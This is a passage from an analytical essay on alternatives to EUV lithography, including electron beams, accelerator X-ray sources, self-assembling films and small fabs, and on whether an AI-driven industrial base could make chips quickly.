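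A more sensitive coating would save time but make the lines more ragged. At 30 µC/cm², about 190 electrons land on each 10 nm square, and that number varies by about 7% by chance. On a 5 nm square the variation is 15%. Finer patterns therefore need more charge and take longer.

The American company Multibeam (2026) sells a machine with many columns. In July it announced the first order from Taiwan for its second-generation model, from National Tsing Hua University, which will use the machine for research. Multibeam says its technology is 100 times as productive as a single beam, according to a conference abstract from SEMI. A Russian start-up says it could expose a wafer in five minutes instead of two weeks, according to TechRadar's *Russia's new lithograph could arrive already behind the rest of the world*. If the machine writes directly with electrons, exposing a wafer in five minutes would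 require a current of about 70 µA at the same dose. The start-up has tested its electron emitters but has not built the full machine.

### X-rays and particle accelerators

A particle accelerator can produce EUV light or X-rays by sending fast electrons through magnets that make them wiggle. The start-up xLight wants to use one to replace only the light source of ASML's machines. According to van Gerven's *XLight gets federal boost for EUV source* (2025), a single accelerator would supply light to twenty or more machines. In June 2026 the US government finalised a $150 million award for a prototype in Albany, New York (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight*, 2026). The company expects to start using the prototype in 2028.

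A stronger source would let each machine print more wafers, but only until the moving stages or the heat in the mirrors limited its speed. The machine would still need all of Zeiss's mirrors. The accelerator also sits in an underground vault, which suits a giant fab better than a small one that a base could copy quickly.

Substrate, another American start-up, wants to replace the whole lithography machine with one that prints with X-rays. It says it has printed 12 nm features with an alignment error of at most 1.6 nm, and Patel and colleagues, who examined its images, find the resolution claim believable. They put the price of such a machine at very roughly $40 million, a tenth of the price of a high-NA EUV machine. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, has worked with Substrate since 2022, although the analysts who wrote the technical assessment had no access to Substrate's confidential information.

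Substrate has not published how many wafers its machine can print in an hour. Tom's Hardware's *American startup Substrate promises 2nm-class chipmaking with particle accelerators* speculates that the machine may draw patterns without a mask, a method that would be far too slow for mass production.

X-rays also cause problems. A photon with half the wavelength carries twice the energy, so the same dose contains half as many photons, and random variation in their number matters more. X-rays also knock electrons loose in the coating, which blurs the pattern, and they can damage the transistors underneath.

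A third company, Inversion Semiconductor, plans to accelerate electrons with a powerful laser and promises to make chips 15 times as fast. The laser is still about 30 metres long and the company is years away from a test machine (凤凰网, *造芯片快15倍！美国初创公司要用X射线挑战ASML*, 2026). According to the same article, the company had raised $500,000 from investors and shares a $750,000 government award with a national laboratory, while ASML spends $5 billion a year on research.

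### Films that arrange themselves

Some plastics can form fine patterns on their own. A block copolymer is a chain molecule with two halves that repel each other but cannot separate because a chemical bond joins them. When a thin film of it warms up, the halves gather into stripes or dots, and the length of the molecules sets the spacing. Researchers have made stripes roughly 11 to 14 nm wide this way.

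Left alone, the stripes wander like the ridges of a fingerprint, so engineers first print a coarser guide pattern that makes them line up. This method is called directed self-assembly. If the guide lines are 84 nm apart and the stripes repeat every 28 nm, the film triples the number of lines. The whole film forms at once, so speed is not a problem. With a five-minute bake, ten hotplates could handle 120 wafers an hour.

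But the film makes only simple repeating patterns, and some stripes join or break in the wrong place. Chipmakers still need another machine to print the guides and to cut the stripes into circuits. Patel and colleagues expect Intel to use self-assembly to assist high-NA EUV machines on its upcoming 14A node.

Self-assembly could also make electron beams more practical. If a film formed the lines and the electron beam only made the cuts, the beam might expose 5% of the wafer. The exposure time would then fall from 5.9 hours to about 18 minutes. This would still require a film with very few faults and a machine that could place every cut within a few nanometres.

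### How long past changes took

New lithography methods have usually taken more than a decade to get from the laboratory to mass production. The dates in the table are approximate because people disagree about what counts as a first demonstration.

| Method | First demonstration | Volume chip production | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV light from excimer lasers | 1982 | mid-1990s | about 13 years |
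| Water between the lens and the wafer (immersion) | 2003 | 2007 | about 4 years |
| EUV | 1986 | 2019 | 33 years |
| X-rays | 1972 | none | 54 years so far |
| Nanoimprint at nanometre scale | 1996 | none at the leading edge | 30 years so far |

EUV took 33 years to develop in large part because chipmakers kept finding ways to print finer lines with longer wavelengths and had little reason to hurry. The same progress sidelined X-ray lithography, although IBM had built chips with it in the 1990s.

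Funding for EUV lithography came in stages. American national laboratories did much of the early research, and in 1997 Intel and other companies formed a consortium to continue it. The laboratories had built a test machine for the consortium by 2001, and ASML delivered its first prototypes in 2006. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought 23% of ASML and helped pay for its research because they now needed the machines. Volume production began in 2019.

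Those last seven years are probably the best guide to how long such a machine takes to develop when money is plentiful and customers are impatient. Much of that time went into engineering steps that had to be done in order. For example, ASML had to make the light source more powerful before it could learn how the mirrors and coatings behaved under stronger light.

Immersion was much quicker because it changed one part of an established machine. A new method would have a similar advantage if the rest of the fab could stay the same. Nanoimprint comes close, since the steps after printing don't have to change. X-ray lithography would take longer. Patel and colleagues estimate that Substrate would need four years in the best case, with two to mature the process, one for customers to design chips and one to increase production. A base that copied existing designs might save part of the design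 year but would still have to wait for test wafers.

AI could remove most of the waiting for customers and much of the design work. Three of the start-ups described above are also only a few years old, so their slow progress is weak evidence about how fast a well-funded effort could go.

### Many slow machines or a few excellent ones

ASML's customers want the machine that prints the most good wafers for the money. For an industrial base meant to double every year, it also matters how quickly more of the machines can be made.

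Suppose simple lithography machines start with 1% of the printing capacity of the excellent ones, and the excellent ones double in number every three years. The simple machines would catch up in ten years if they doubled every year, or in four years if they doubled every six months.

The base could tolerate very inefficient lithography. By Patel's figures, three and a half EUV machines print enough wafers each year for a gigawatt of AI chips, and about 1,500 1 µA electron-beam machines could match that output. At an illustrative price of $20 million each, they would cost about $31 billion. Spread over ten years of use, that is $3.1 billion per gigawatt, or 6% of the cost of the data centre. Tripling the dose to print finer patterns would raise the share to nearly a fifth. Today's chipmakers would not pay that when they can buy from ASML, but a base that could not get EUV machines might.

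These electron machines might not be easy to copy, though. They need no EUV mirrors, but they need hundreds of thousands of tiny electrodes, which are made in a fab, and stages that hold their position to within a fraction of a nanometre.

Fast growth also makes short-lived machines more worthwhile. If an economy doubles every year, a machine that works for one year is worth half as much as one that works for ten, because half of the longer-lived machine's value comes in its first year. At an interest rate of 5%, the one-year machine is worth only an eighth as much. Binder discusses this preference for cheap, disposable equipment in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*. This preference could make short-lived stamps and roughly built tools that chipmakers now reject acceptable.

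Binder's work on old production methods supports the same conclusion. He finds that the fastest growth rate American methods could sustain has more than halved since 1947, because companies replaced workers with expensive machines. Chip-making has made this shift more fully than almost any other industry, so it might seem to have the most to gain from returning to older methods.

A fab from 1985 makes chips that are decades out of date, whereas a steel mill from 1947 still makes useful steel. Older methods could make the base's motor controllers but not the processors that run its AI workers. Even at the leading edge, the newest machine is not always the best choice. Patel, Koch and Graphein (2023), in *ASML Dilemma*, calculated that two exposures on a standard EUV machine would cost less than one on a high-NA machine until about 2030, because very fine features need so much light that the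 high-NA machine has to slow down.

### Small fabs and coarse chips

Minimal Fab, a Japanese project led by the research institute AIST, uses wafers half an inch across and machines about 30 cm wide. Sealed containers carry the wafers between machines, so the building needs no cleanroom. A projector prints the pattern without a mask, in features of about half a micrometre or larger. The designers wanted a production line to cost about a thousandth as much as a large fab.

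A half-inch wafer has about 1/575 of the area of a 300 mm wafer. If every machine finished one wafer a minute, which was the project's target, about 1,300 lines would process as much wafer area as a fab that starts 100,000 large wafers a month. Companies have used the system mainly for research and small batches. Its advantage for a growing industrial base is that a line can start work with a few dozen small machines, while a leading-edge fab needs 2,000 large ones before it can start.

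In 2021 Sam Zeloof, an American student, made a chip in his parents' garage with 100 transistors and features about 10 micrometres wide. He later co-founded Atomic Semi to build small, fast fabs.

A serious industrial base would probably use bigger machines that are still simple by ASML's standards. Canon (2024) introduced one that prints 130 wafers of 200 mm an hour, with features a few tenths of a micrometre wide. If each wafer needs 20 printed layers, one machine can finish about 57,000 wafers a year. That would be enough for about 75,000 humanoids, even if coarser features tripled the silicon in each robot. Coarse lithography would be one of the easiest parts of chip-making to expand, though the base would also need pure silicon, etching machines and much else.

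Several companies make such equipment. In November 2026 Canon announced its first dry 193 nm machine in 24 years (辛, 2026, *时隔24年，佳能再次推出ArF干式半导体光刻机新产品*). The lens described in the article should print features as small as about 60 nm.

Chips with coarse features can do a lot of industrial work. The PUMA, a robot arm used in factories in the 1980s, had a small processor for each joint. The first chips in that processor family had a few thousand transistors and features of about 8 micrometres. Machine tools of the same period ran on similar parts. An industrial base could make its own power switches, motor controllers and simple sensors this way, though they would need more silicon and electricity than modern ones.

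Memory would be harder. Manufacturers made 4-megabit chips with features of roughly 0.8 micrometres, and a gigabyte takes about 2,000 of those chips.

A base that could make only coarse chips could not practically run AI on them. Intel's 486 processor of 1989, with features of 1 micrometre, did about a million arithmetic operations a second on a few watts. If a human brain is taken as 1 PFLOP/s, matching it would take a billion of these processors and several gigawatts. Coarse chips designed for AI might do a hundred times better, but the equivalent of one brain would still need tens of megawatts, compared with about 400 watts for a modern server. The base could copy its robots' bodies but would have to import or stockpile the chips that run the robots' AI.

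### Building atom by atom

Forethought describes a last stage of the industrial explosion in which tiny machines build almost anything. Smaller machines can work faster because their parts have less distance to cover at the same speed. Small living things can also copy themselves quickly. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit-fly populations in days, and rats in about six weeks. Forethought concludes that robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

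Atomically precise manufacturing, which would put each atom exactly where a design calls for it, is the most ambitious alternative to today's lithography machines. It would remove the lithography bottleneck because it would not need to print patterns with light.

Researchers have only taken first steps toward building things from individual atoms and molecules. In 1989 IBM scientists spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. In 2012 a team in Australia made a transistor from a single phosphorus atom, using a microscope's needle to pull hydrogen atoms off a silicon surface where the phosphorus was to go. Chemists can also fold DNA into tiny shapes. Nobody has built a general-purpose machine that makes copies of itself atom by atom.

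Speed is the obvious difficulty for a microscope needle. A square centimetre of silicon has about 700 trillion surface atoms, so a needle that placed a thousand atoms a second would take more than 20,000 years to cover it once. Engineers would need enormous numbers of needles working in parallel, which today they would make with lithography. They would also need a lot of computing power to simulate the chemistry. Developing atomically precise manufacturing may therefore require the advanced chips that it is supposed to replace.

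Forethought says AI might develop nanotechnology before robot factories have multiplied. One route that does not start in a fab is through biology, because cells already assemble molecules precisely and copy themselves. But they build mostly with proteins in water, and nobody knows how to get from there to a working processor.
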